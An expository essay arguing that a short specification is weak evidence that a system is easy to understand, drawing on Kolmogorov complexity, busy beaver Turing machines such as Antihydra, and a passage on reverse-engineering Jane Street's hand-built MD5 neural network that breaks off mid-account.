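# Description length as evidence of how hard a system is to understand

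## The argument from a short specification

Many complicated systems come from short sets of instructions. An animal grows from an egg that carries a genome. A few pages of code control the training of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. The instructions are the specification, and the finished body or network is the product. The description length of either is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language. The specification usually has a far shorter description length than the product.

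Some writers have seen in that gap a reason to think that people can reverse-engineer the product. If so little goes into making a brain, there cannot be so very much to find out about it. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. The specification is short.
2. So the product contains little information.
3. So there is little in the product to understand.
4. So understanding the product is within human reach.

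*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, argues from the modest genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees that people could jointly grasp the principles of thought. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has similarly used the genome's size to cap the amount of code a simulated brain would need. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes a more guarded version of the argument from training code. Fewer than a hundred lines define a network that learns to recognise objects, so people can understand how the network comes about, even if its trained weights stay opaque.

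The inferences can fail separately. If information enters the product from somewhere other than the specification, a short specification is weak evidence of how much the product contains. Even when the product contains little information, getting from the instructions to the result may take a long computation.

### How genomes and training runs make their products

A genome is the DNA that a cell carries, a sequence of four chemical letters in which each position takes two bits to record. Some stretches, the genes, determine proteins. The cell copies a gene into RNA, a related molecule, and a molecular machine called the ribosome moves along the copy, adding one amino acid to a growing chain for every three letters. The chain folds into a protein, the kind of molecule that carries out most of the cell's functions. Under 2 per cent of human DNA codes for protein, according to *Is your brain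 more complicated than your fridge?* (2022), and part of the rest controls which genes a cell uses and when. Proteins attach to these control stretches and switch nearby genes on or off. For example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* makes its enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose, a better fuel, is scarce. An animal's egg divides repeatedly, and nearly every daughter cell inherits the same genome. The cells become different because signals from neighbours, and chemicals whose concentration varies across the embryo, switch on different genes in different places. This process also depends on the egg, which supplies the first ribosomes and proteins and, in many species, the first chemical gradients. Surroundings, experience and chance also shape the animal as it grows.

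A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the text so far, into an output, such as a probability for every possible next word. A programmer writes down the shape of the formula, a training objective (the quantity that training should improve, here the probability that the network gives to the word that really came next) and a rule for adjusting the weights. The program sets the weights to random numbers, then repeats the following steps. It takes some examples from the data, computes the network's outputs, measures the error, or loss, and calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step against its slope, replacing *w* with *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is the step size. For example,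 suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w* = 0.5, and the right answer for the input 2 is 3. The network outputs 1, so the squared error is 4 and the slope is −8. With η = 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the error drops to 1.44. Large networks do the same with billions of weights at once. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, was trained on a collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). No programmer chooses the final weights, which are the values left after the last training step.

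### Kolmogorov complexity

Saying that a product "contains little information" requires a measure of the information in a single finished object. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, count any input the program reads as part of that length, and much of the argument below depends on this convention.

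A row of ten thousand 1s has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near ten thousand bits, because there are too few short programs to describe most strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. The chance that a record of coin tosses will compress by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million.

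The choice of programming language changes the measure by at most a constant. Someone with a short Java program for *x* can get a LISP program for *x* by writing a Java compiler in LISP and putting it in front of the Java program. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of a compiler in one direction or the other, which is the same for every *x*. This constant hardly matters for very long strings but can dominate the measured complexity of short ones, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice it can be arbitrarily large.

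This complicates the version of the argument that starts from genomes. A living cell "runs" the genome, so turning the DNA sequence into a computer program with the same result would require adding a simulation of the cell's chemistry, and nobody knows how long the shortest adequate simulation is. A count of DNA letters and a count of lines of code are both description lengths, but they are in different languages, with a constant of unknown size between them.

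It is also impossible to write a program that computes K(*x*) for every *x*. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to search for the first string with complexity at least *m*. The second program would need only a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log *m* bits to specify *m*, which for large *m* is far less than *m*. It would therefore describe the string in fewer than *m* bits, contradicting the string's complexity of at least *m*. In practice, people find upper bounds on K by producing a description, such as the output of a compression program like gzip. The complexity is at most the length of that output plus the length of the decompressor.

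### The bound with outside information

Let *p* be the specification and *x* the product. Let *d* be the outside information, meaning everything that enters the product from elsewhere, such as training data, random seeds, the contents of the egg cell, and experience. Running *p* on *d* yields *x*.

Now join three pieces into one program: an interpreter for the language of the specification, then *p*, then *d*. The interpreter runs *p*, feeds it *d*, and out comes *x*. The joint program has to mark where each piece stops, which is cheap. In the standard code that Grünwald and Vitányi describe, a string of n bits carries a header of about 2 log n + 1 bits that gives its length, or some 41 bits for a string of a million. The result is one program that prints *x*. K(*x*) is the length of the shortest such program, so it cannot be greater:

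K(*x*) ≤ |*p*| + |*d*| + *c*

Here |*p*| and |*d*| are the lengths of *p* and *d*, including their headers, and *c* is the total length of the interpreter and the code that joins the pieces.

The inequality fails without *d*. Let *p* be a program a few bytes long that copies its input to its output, and let *d* be the record of a million coin tosses. The product is then the same million tosses, and its complexity is almost certainly close to a million bits. So a short specification does not imply a product with little information. It does limit the conditional complexity K(*x*|*d*), the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *d*. Since K(*x*|*d*) ≤ |*p*| + *c*, a short specification adds little information to what came in from outside. The conclusion that the product contains little information also requires the premise that little came in from outside, which the four-step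 argument does not include.

That premise is false for a language model. The training code is a few pages long, while 300 billion training tokens at two bytes each take up 600 gigabytes. Even with *d* included, the bound helps little, because a list of a billion weights at 16 bits each takes up only 2 gigabytes.

It is harder to measure how much of the data ends up in the weights. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, estimate it by treating the training run as a way of sending a message. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the data piece by piece, using fewer bits for a piece the more probable it is under the current network, and both train on each piece before the next is sent. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained weights. Subtracting the bits needed to send the same data under the final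 network leaves an estimate of the information in the weights. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Data that the network cannot learn from leave the curve flat and add nothing to the area. Finzi and colleagues call the subtraction a heuristic because it takes one upper bound away from another. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since supported it with a proof that the remainder bounds a description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training algorithm would produce on those inputs.

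The random starting weights usually add little to the length of the specification. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* treats them as incompressible, which is right for truly random numbers. But training programs normally take them from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short seed into a long string that looks random. Given the generator, the weights can be reproduced from the seed alone, which is only a few bytes long.

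Some products take in almost nothing from outside. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, using no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. Yet its weights take up megabytes, and it plays better than any human. By the bound, those weights have low Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues think it absurd to conclude that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, and they blame the measure, which allows unlimited computing time. If they are right, the inference from little information to little to understand is doubtful even where the missing premise holds.

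### A million digits of pi

The same problem appears in a case small enough to inspect completely. One decimal digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so a million digits of pi take about 415 kilobytes to store. Gibbons's *Unbounded Spigot Algorithms for the Digits of Pi* gives a Haskell program of under 200 characters that produces digits for as long as the computer has memory. The program draws on no data, so *d* is empty. The specification is short and the product contains little information, as the argument requires.

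Nor is there any mystery about how the program works. It starts from the identity

π = 2 + 1/3 × (2 + 2/5 × (2 + 3/7 × (2 + …)))

and takes in the brackets one at a time, keeping a running formula for everything so far. Whatever remains to the right lies between 3 and 4. The program puts 3 and then 4 into the running formula, and if both results have the same whole-number part, that number is the next digit. After the first bracket the formula is 2 + *x*/3, which gives 3 for *x* = 3 and 3.33 for *x* = 4, so the first digit is 3. The program prints it, subtracts it, multiplies what is left by ten, and carries on, taking in another bracket whenever the two results disagree.

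A reader who has followed this has a complete and correct description of the million digits, but still cannot say what the 900,000th digit is until somebody computes it. Each bracket in Gibbons's program roughly halves the range in which the answer can lie, so a digit takes about 3.3 brackets on average, and the program would go through about 3 million brackets to reach the 900,000th digit. Knowing how often each digit appears hardly helps. In the count on the University of Exeter's *Pi to more decimal places than you will ever need*, the most common digit among the first million decimals is 5, with 100,359 appearances, and the least common is 6, with 99,548. Someone who always guessed 5 would be right 10.04 per cent of the time.

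One may object that this ignorance is trivial, because a computer can remove it quickly. That is true of pi, but it is a fact about running time and has nothing to do with the length of the program. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives a case where the cure is not so cheap. The largest known prime in 2011 was 2^43112609 − 1. "The first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1" is also an exact description of one number, barely longer, and a programmer could write a program certain to find that number eventually. Yet nobody would have called it a known prime. Aaronson's explanation is that a fast method exists for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1, while nobody has a comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime after it. On this account a description gives knowledge of a thing only if there is a feasible route from the one to the other.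 (Logical depth, roughly the running time of an object's shortest programs, is a formal measure of how long that route is.)

### What it can mean to understand the product

A reader of the pi program can learn exactly where the digits come from without being able to predict them. Whether understanding is "within reach" therefore depends on whether one wants to predict what the product does, explain its mechanism, change it deliberately, or trace an output back to the input that caused it.

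A useful prediction takes less computation than running the system. An experiment by Finzi and colleagues bears on whether a short specification makes such prediction easier. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1, where a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits specify a rule completely. The researchers trained language models to predict, from a random starting row of 64 cells, what the row would be after 48 steps. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly on rule 54 as they got more computing power. The experiment tested only one kind of predictor on a limited computing budget, and a better one might make progress on rule 30. But description length can't explain the differences in these results, because all three specifications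 are eight bits long. The amount of computation between start and finish is also the same for all three.

Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights and activity which computations it performs. A list of all the weights is exact, but few would call it an explanation. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a program of a given size has a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm whose own description is smaller by a stated margin. The paper counts having a succinct algorithm as a strong form of explainability for a neural network. The short description also has to be of the computation itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that looks for a short description of the weights that matter on a given input, but acknowledges that this is not yet a short description of the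 computation the network carries out with them. The training code and data together can also be a compact description of the weights, and they show how the weights arose, but they don't explain how the network gets from a question to an answer.

Changing a system on purpose may take less knowledge than that. Farmers bred cattle and wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about DNA. A specification provides one way to make changes, by editing the instructions and producing the thing again. This works well when the desired change corresponds to something in the instructions. A programmer can replace the series in the pi program and get the digits of another number. But no setting in the program controls the 900,000th digit alone, so the programmer would have to write in an exception to change only that digit.

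Working backwards from a system's output can be hard even when the system is easy to run and its instructions are public. Multiplying two large primes is fast, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for ordinary computers when the primes are large enough. Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but no efficient method can, except with negligible probability, find an input that gives a stated output. Modern cryptography rests on the conjecture that such functions exist. Kolmogorov complexity does not capture this difference in difficulty. If a reversible function has a short program, its inverse has a program only a constant longer, which tries every possible input until one gives the right output. On large inputs, that search takes too long to be useful. Finzi and colleagues found the same asymmetry in trained networks. They ran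 rule 30 for eight steps and trained one model to predict the result from the starting row and another to recover the starting row from the result. The forward model reached the theoretical optimum but the backward model did not, although the same eight-bit rule defines both tasks.

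## Turing machines with five and six states

The pi program is short, but it relies on Haskell, a large language with a large compiler. Turing machines are a cleaner test of the argument. The complete instructions for a small one fit in a table of ten or twelve entries, and its tape starts with only zeros, so the machine uses no information from outside the table.

Alan Turing introduced these machines in 1936 as a mathematical model of computation. Each machine has a tape that is endless in both directions and divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The machine's head is over one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, labeled with letters. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in the cell and follows the table entry for its current state and that symbol. For example, the entry "1, right, B" means write a 1, move one cell right and switch to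 state B. The machine halts if it reaches a blank entry. Given enough states, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer program can.

Here is the whole specification of a six-state machine with the nickname Antihydra:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, right, B | 1, right, A |
| B | 0, left, C | 1, left, E |
| C | 1, left, D | 1, left, C |
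| D | 1, left, A | 0, left, B |
| E | 1, left, F | 1, right, E |
| F | (blank) | 0, right, A |

Antihydra starts in state A. It writes a 1, moves right and switches to state B. There it reads a 0, leaves it unchanged, moves left and switches to state C. After 11 steps the tape has four 1s in a row, and the machine is in state E with its head just to the right of them.

A table for *n* states has 2*n* entries. Each entry is either blank or one of 4*n* instructions, since there are two symbols to write, two directions and *n* next states. There are therefore 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, possible five-state tables, and 44 bits are enough to identify any one of them. For six states there are 25^12 tables, or about 60 quadrillion, and identifying one takes 56 bits, as much as seven characters of plain text. So anything a six-state machine leaves on its tape has a Kolmogorov complexity of at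 most 56 bits plus the length of a program that simulates Turing machines. The first two steps of the four-step argument hold here about as well as they ever could.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long such a machine can run before it halts. The busy beaver number S(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state machine that eventually halts when started on a tape of zeros. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

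### Settling the five-state machines

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this is the record, someone had to prove that every five-state machine still running after that many steps will run for ever. Allen Brady, who had worked out S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group made up mostly of amateurs, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

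The group reduced the 16.7 trillion tables to 181,385,789 machines. Their program starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches an entry that is still blank. It then makes one copy of the table for each way of filling in that entry and continues with each copy. Tables that differ only in entries the machine never uses therefore count once, as do tables that differ only in the names of their states.

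The group then ran each machine through a series of deciders, programs that classify a machine as halting, never halting or undecided. Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine for every machine whether it halts, so the group wrote several, each suited to a different kind of behaviour.

| Method | Machines settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for loops | 175,373,810 | 96.7% |
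| Closed sets built from short blocks of tape | 6,005,142 | 3.3% |
| Closed sets built from repeated words | 6,577 | 0.004% |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Closed sets supplied by hand or by a separate search | 40 | under 0.0001% |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | under 0.0001% |
| Individual proofs | 13 | under 0.0001% |

A machine is in a loop if its state, head position and tape all return to what they were before, or if the same pattern keeps recurring further along the tape. The closed-set methods work on machines that don't repeat themselves so plainly. They look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, includes none in which the machine halts, and is closed, meaning that one step from any member leads to another member. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. The set may include many situations the machine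 never reaches, which makes it easier to find than an exact account of the machine's behaviour. The most productive of these methods records only which short blocks of symbols can occur on either side of the head, and it proved that six million machines never halt without anyone having to know what they were doing.

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. Most are named after Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, who listed them among his unsolved cases in 2003. Skelet #1 runs for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop, and each round of the loop takes 8,468,569,863 steps. Skelet #10 keeps two counters, one at each end of the tape, that both count in sums of Fibonacci numbers, and it would halt if they ever got out of sync. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proved that Skelet #17, the last machine to be solved, never halts. A contributor with the pseudonym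 mxdys gave a different proof for the same machine in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. That proof is almost 7,000 lines long, although the machine can be specified in 44 bits.

The whole five-state result is also proved in Coq. Mxdys wrote the enumeration and the deciders inside the proof. Coq therefore checks that they are correct and then runs them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to inspect only a 121-line file with the definitions and the final statement.

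The record machine turned out to be easy to explain. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* gives a rule that the mathematician Pascal Michel proved equivalent to the machine's table in 1993. The rule starts with *x* = 0 and repeatedly divides *x* by 3 to find the remainder. If the remainder is 0, *x* becomes (5*x* + 18)/3. If it is 1, *x* becomes (5*x* + 22)/3. If it is 2, the process halts. The sequence goes 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114 and so on, and halts at the fifteenth number, 12,284, which is the first with remainder 2. If the remainders were random, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 290. A person can therefore work out by hand in a few minutes what the machine does in 47 million steps.

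### Antihydra

Antihydra also follows a rule on whole numbers. Every so often its tape holds a row of *a* ones, a single zero and then a row of *b* ones, with the head at the right-hand end in state E. The first such moment comes after 11 steps, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 4. The head then sweeps back and forth until it produces the next arrangement of this kind. The proof in BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* follows these sweeps step by step and shows what they do:

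- If *b* is even, *a* goes up by 2 and *b* becomes 3*b*/2 + 2.
- If *b* is odd and *a* is above zero, *a* goes down by 1 and *b* becomes (3*b* + 3)/2.
- If *b* is odd and *a* is zero, the machine halts.

The rule looks simpler with *x* = *b* + 4. Start with *x* = 8 and repeatedly add half of *x* to itself, rounding down. Keep a score, which is *a*, that rises by 2 when *x* is even and falls by 1 when *x* is odd. The machine halts if the score has to drop below zero, which happens as soon as the odd numbers so far are more than twice as many as the even ones. The first few rounds go as follows:

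| *x* | Even or odd | Score afterwards | Steps the machine takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | even | 2 | 47 |
| 12 | even | 4 | 111 |
| 18 | even | 6 | 250 |
| 27 | odd | 5 | 500 |
| 40 | even | 7 | 1,209 |
| 60 | even | 9 | 2,713 |

The next numbers are 90, 135 and 202.

Antihydra's rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which Lothar Collatz devised in 1937. His rule replaces *x* with *x*/2 if it is even and 3*x* + 1 if it is odd, and the conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. Both rules choose between two simple formulas according to whether *x* is even or odd, and in both cases the difficulty is determining how even and odd numbers are distributed over an unlimited run. Brubaker stresses that nobody knows of an exact link, so a proof of one conjecture would not automatically settle the other. Collatz's conjecture covers every starting number, while Antihydra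 starts from only one. BusyBeaverWiki also connects Antihydra to a long-standing problem of Kurt Mahler's about the powers of 3/2. Antihydra's numbers grow like a constant times (3/2)^*n*, and Mahler's problem involves whether such numbers are even or odd after rounding.

There is a good reason to think that Antihydra never halts. Suppose that each *x* is even or odd with equal probability, like a coin toss. Let P(*n*) be the chance that a score of *n* ever falls to −1. After one toss the score is either *n* − 1 or *n* + 2, so

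P(*n*) = ½ P(*n* − 1) + ½ P(*n* + 2)

The solution that equals 1 at *n* = −1 and approaches 0 as *n* grows is P(*n*) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(*n*+1), or about 0.618^(*n*+1). At the starting score of 0, the chance of halting would be 62 per cent. But the first three numbers are all even, which raises the score to 6 and lowers the chance to about 3 per cent. The score rises by half a point per round on average. People have followed the rule for 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, by which time the score had passed 137 billion. The chance that it will fall to −1 from there is less than 1 in 10^(28 billion).

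This is not a proof because nothing in the machine is random. The table fixes every *x*, and some unnoticed pattern could in principle produce a very long run of odd numbers. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models can give a machine a 100 per cent chance of halting when it provably never does. Running Antihydra for longer can settle the question only if it halts. At the end of October 2026 the wiki still listed the problem as unsolved. Google DeepMind's collection of open conjectures in Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs, includes it with the comment that it might be solvable but seems quite hard.

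The rule completely explains Antihydra's mechanism and also allows prediction. Each round takes the machine about 2.25 times as many steps as the one before, so 2^38 rounds correspond to a number of machine steps with about 97 billion digits. The rule itself can be applied faster, because whether the next *t* numbers are even or odd depends only on the last *t* binary digits of *x*. A program can therefore work through those digits separately and multiply the rest by 3^*t* in a single operation. People still don't know whether the machine ever halts, which is a question about its whole infinite future.

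### The undecided six-state machines

Antihydra is one of many undecided six-state machines. The enumeration for six states contains about 33 billion machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*, a review of the year 2025, contributors cut the number of undecided machines from 3,571 to 1,326 that year. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) gives a count of 1,214 at the end of February 2026, after stronger deciders and faster simulators had settled another hundred that month. One of those machines halted after 30,505,241,149,212 steps. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports 608 undecided machines as of 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately.

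AI models contributed to the later part of this work but had little to do with the five-state result. Blanchard and colleagues state that mxdys's proof used no AI code completion. For six states, BusyBeaverWiki credits AI with assistance, complete solutions and formal proofs, especially among the last thousand machines. The wiki does not record how many of them AI settled alone, and ordinary deciders and simulators also removed many machines in the same period. The count of 608 therefore reflects the methods people had in October 2026, and some of those machines may turn out to be easy.

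At least a dozen of the undecided machines resemble Antihydra in that whether they halt depends on a Collatz-like problem. Contributors call these machines Cryptids. Probabilistic arguments suggest that some of them halt and others don't, and that one has a 2 in 5 chance of halting.

The six-state record is also out of all proportion to the extra 12 bits of specification. In June 2025 mxdys found a machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a number that Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* explains with towers of powers. The first tower, 2^2^2^…, contains about 65,000 twos, and its value is the number of twos in a second tower. The machine runs for more steps than the value of the second tower. No computer could simulate this step by step, but people have proved that the machine halts and explained how it works. Shawn Ligocki, a veteran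 of the search, gives an explanation in a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. The machine applies a function that builds towers of this sort, checks a remainder, and either halts or repeats the process. The function comes from a loop around a binary counter.

### Limits on what a short specification guarantees

No computable function of a program's length limits the running time of every program that halts, and the jump from five states to six illustrates this. Suppose some computable function *f* were at least as large as S(*n*) for every *n*. A program could then take any *n*-state machine, compute *f*(*n*) and run the machine for that many steps. If the machine was still running, it would never halt, because every *n*-state machine that halts does so within S(*n*) steps. The program could therefore decide whether any machine halts, which Turing proved impossible.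 So there is no general way to calculate, from the length of a specification alone, even a very generous limit on the computation needed to get from the specification to the product.

In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit on proofs, now called Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. It applies to any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can list. For each such set, there is a number *L* such that "K(*x*) > *L*" can't be proved for any particular string *x*, although it is true of all but finitely many strings. The proof uses a program that lists proofs from the axioms until it finds one of a statement "K(*x*) > *L*", then prints that *x*. As in the argument that no program can compute K, this program is shorter than *L* bits when *L* is large enough. If the search succeeded, the program would be a description of *x* shorter than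 *L* bits, so the proved statement would be false. It could also be disproved from the same axioms, which would contradict their consistency.

Finding a short description of an object proves that one exists, but by Chaitin's theorem, no proof from the chosen axioms can show that a particular object has no description shorter than a certain length. A long, fruitless search for a short description of a system is therefore evidence that none exists, but searching longer can't prove it.

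Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent set of axioms of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, directly limits what can be proved about short programs. Aaronson describes a 643-state machine that goes through all the theorems of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts only if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC could prove the value of S(643), it could also prove that this machine runs for more steps than that, and therefore for ever, which would prove ZFC's own consistency. The table of a 643-state machine takes up less than 2 kilobytes. People have since built smaller machines of the same type for other theories. theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on Mastodon, quotes the Busy Beaver Challenge's report of a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. Its table fits into 500 bytes. A contributor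 found the machine in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These machines' designers know what every part does and why it is there. The machines therefore show that someone can fully understand a mechanism and still be unable to answer a question about its behaviour, but they don't show that short programs tend to have incomprehensible mechanisms.

### Slow products and shortcuts

A long running time does not by itself make a machine's output hard to describe. The five-state record machine halts after 47 million steps, leaving a tape that contains 101, then 001 repeated 4,095 times, then a final 1. An ordinary program can print the same string almost at once with a simple loop.

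Charles Bennett's 1988 measure, logical depth, excludes such detours. In one common version, the depth of a string is the shortest running time among all programs that print it and are at most *s* bits longer than the shortest one, where *s* is a margin chosen in advance. A row of ten thousand 1s and a record of ten thousand coin tosses are both shallow, because the shortest program for each runs quickly. A deep string has a short description, but every program close to the shortest length takes a long time to print it.

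Deep strings exist. Suppose the time limit for strings of *n* bits is 2^*n* steps. There are fewer than 2^*n* programs shorter than *n* bits, so there is at least one *n*-bit string that none of them prints within the limit. A short program can find the first such string by running each of these programs for 2^*n* steps and checking which strings are missing. That program has to specify little more than *n*, so the string has a very short description, but every program that prints it within the time limit is at least as long as the string. The same argument works with any other computable time limit. So a string can contain little information and still leave a lot to understand, at least for anyone who wants an explanation that is both short and quick to use.

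In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no way to find its state after many steps with much less work than going through them. Part of the support for this idea comes from theorems such as the one Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, that some problems a program can solve in a given time can't be solved in substantially less. But the problems in their proof were constructed for the purpose. Wolfram went further in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) with the principle of computational equivalence, a loosely worded conjecture that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is as sophisticated as any computation can be. If that is true, irreducibility would be common. Wolfram's favourite example is rule 30, the eight-bit rule that the language models of Finzi and colleagues failed on.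 The models' failure fits the conjecture but can't establish it. In 2019 Wolfram was still offering a prize for a proof that finding the *n*th cell in the rule's central column takes at least about *n* steps of work.

The small Turing machines give some evidence against expecting irreducibility everywhere. Michel's rule replaces 47 million steps with 15, and the rule for Antihydra skips astronomically many steps. Michel (2015), in *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition*, found that small machines reach very big numbers mostly by simulating Collatz-like functions. Brubaker adds that the most notable machines with five and six states all turned out to have fairly simple high-level descriptions, although some researchers had expected the longest-running ones to have none.

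The six-state part of that evidence is biased toward machines with shortcuts. Nobody can run a machine step by step for 10^40 steps, so a machine that runs that long can become a record-holder only if somebody finds a shortcut. Otherwise it stays on the list of undecided machines. The five-state evidence doesn't have this bias, because the group settled every machine, and the longest-running ones still had simple descriptions.

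### How common the hard machines are

A defender of the argument from a short specification can reply that all these difficulties are rare, and the figures support this. Of the 48,379,894 five-state machines that halt, all but 12,459 do so within 130 steps, and only 183 run for more than 4,100. Of those that never halt, more than 95 per cent can be identified as loops within the first 130 steps. With six states, about one machine in 25 million was still undecided in October 2026. The theorems don't contradict this, because they only rule out a guarantee that covers every short program. On this reading, Antihydra shows that a short program can be hard to understand, but a short specification is still decent evidence that a system will be easy to work out.

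Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved a theorem in 2006 that seems to support the same view. For Turing machines whose tape is endless in only one direction, a single program can decide whether a machine halts for a share of machines that approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. The theorem holds, however, because nearly all of those machines run off the closed end of the tape before they do anything interesting.

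The five-state machines are easy for a similar reason. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of them end up repeating one pattern further and further along the tape. The high success rate mostly reflects the fact that a table filled in at random usually produces something trivial. Natural selection and engineers have kept the genomes and training programs that produce something elaborate, so the share of easy cases among all short specifications is weak evidence about them. The busy beaver machines are also an unrepresentative sample, because people picked them for running as long as possible.

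A machine can also be "settled" without anyone understanding what it does. The deciders only determine whether a machine halts, and the closed-set methods can do that without examining its actual behaviour. People did work out the behaviour of the thirteen machines that needed individual proofs.

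## A neural network built by hand to compute a hash function

The busy beaver machines are hard to understand largely because they run for so long. Hash functions take a fraction of a second to compute, so they are hard for a different reason. In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a neural network with all its weights and invited people to work out what it did. The firm gave one example, the input "vegetable dog" with the output 0, and suggested starting with the last two layers. The network outputs 0 for almost every input. In 2026 Jane Street published an account of how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

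The network has 2,721 layers of weights and takes up 1.1 gigabytes, according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026). Its designers chose the weights by hand, without training, so that it would compute MD5, which turns a message of any length into a 128-bit value called a hash.

Rivest (1992), in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, specifies the whole function in just over three pages. MD5 pads the message, cuts it into blocks of 512 bits and divides each block into sixteen 32-bit words. Four 32-bit registers start with fixed values, and each block then goes through 64 steps of the form

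*a* = *b* + ((*a* + F(*b*, *c*, *d*) + *X* + *T*) <<< *s*)

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the registers, which swap roles from step to step. *X* is a word of the message, and "<<< *s*" rotates the bits *s* places to the left. In the first 16 steps, F takes each bit from *c* where *b* has a 1 and from *d* where *b* has a 0. Later steps use three other functions of the same kind. The constant *T* in step *i* is the whole-number part of 2^32 × |sin *i*|, so even the table of constants has a short description.

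A program that builds the network needs the MD5 algorithm, rules for turning MD5's operations into layers, and the 16 bytes of one particular hash. The network therefore has a low Kolmogorov complexity for its size, and almost everything in it comes from the specification.

### How Alex solved it

Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers and concluded that somebody had designed the network by hand. The last two layers compare sixteen computed bytes with sixteen stored ones. For a computed byte *v* and a stored byte *x*, they calculate

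ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first stored byte is 199. If *v* is also 199, the sum is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If *v* is 200, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and if *v* is 198, all three terms are 0. The last layer adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if every byte matches.

The rest of the network had to be the calculation that produced the sixteen bytes. Alex spent hours tracing connections without finding a part he could understand. He then rewrote the network as an integer linear program, a set of linear constraints on whole-number unknowns, and gave it to a solver, which never finished.

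So he simplified the network. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80 per cent of the nodes only copied a value, so he removed them. Where a node's inputs could never be negative, ReLU had no effect, so he folded the node into the next layer. He also merged nodes with identical inputs. This reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

Next he worked out, layer by layer, what range of values each node could take. Many nodes could only be 0 or 1. This let him restate the problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The new version had 200,000 variables, and after a day the solver had reduced them to 20,000 but made no further progress.

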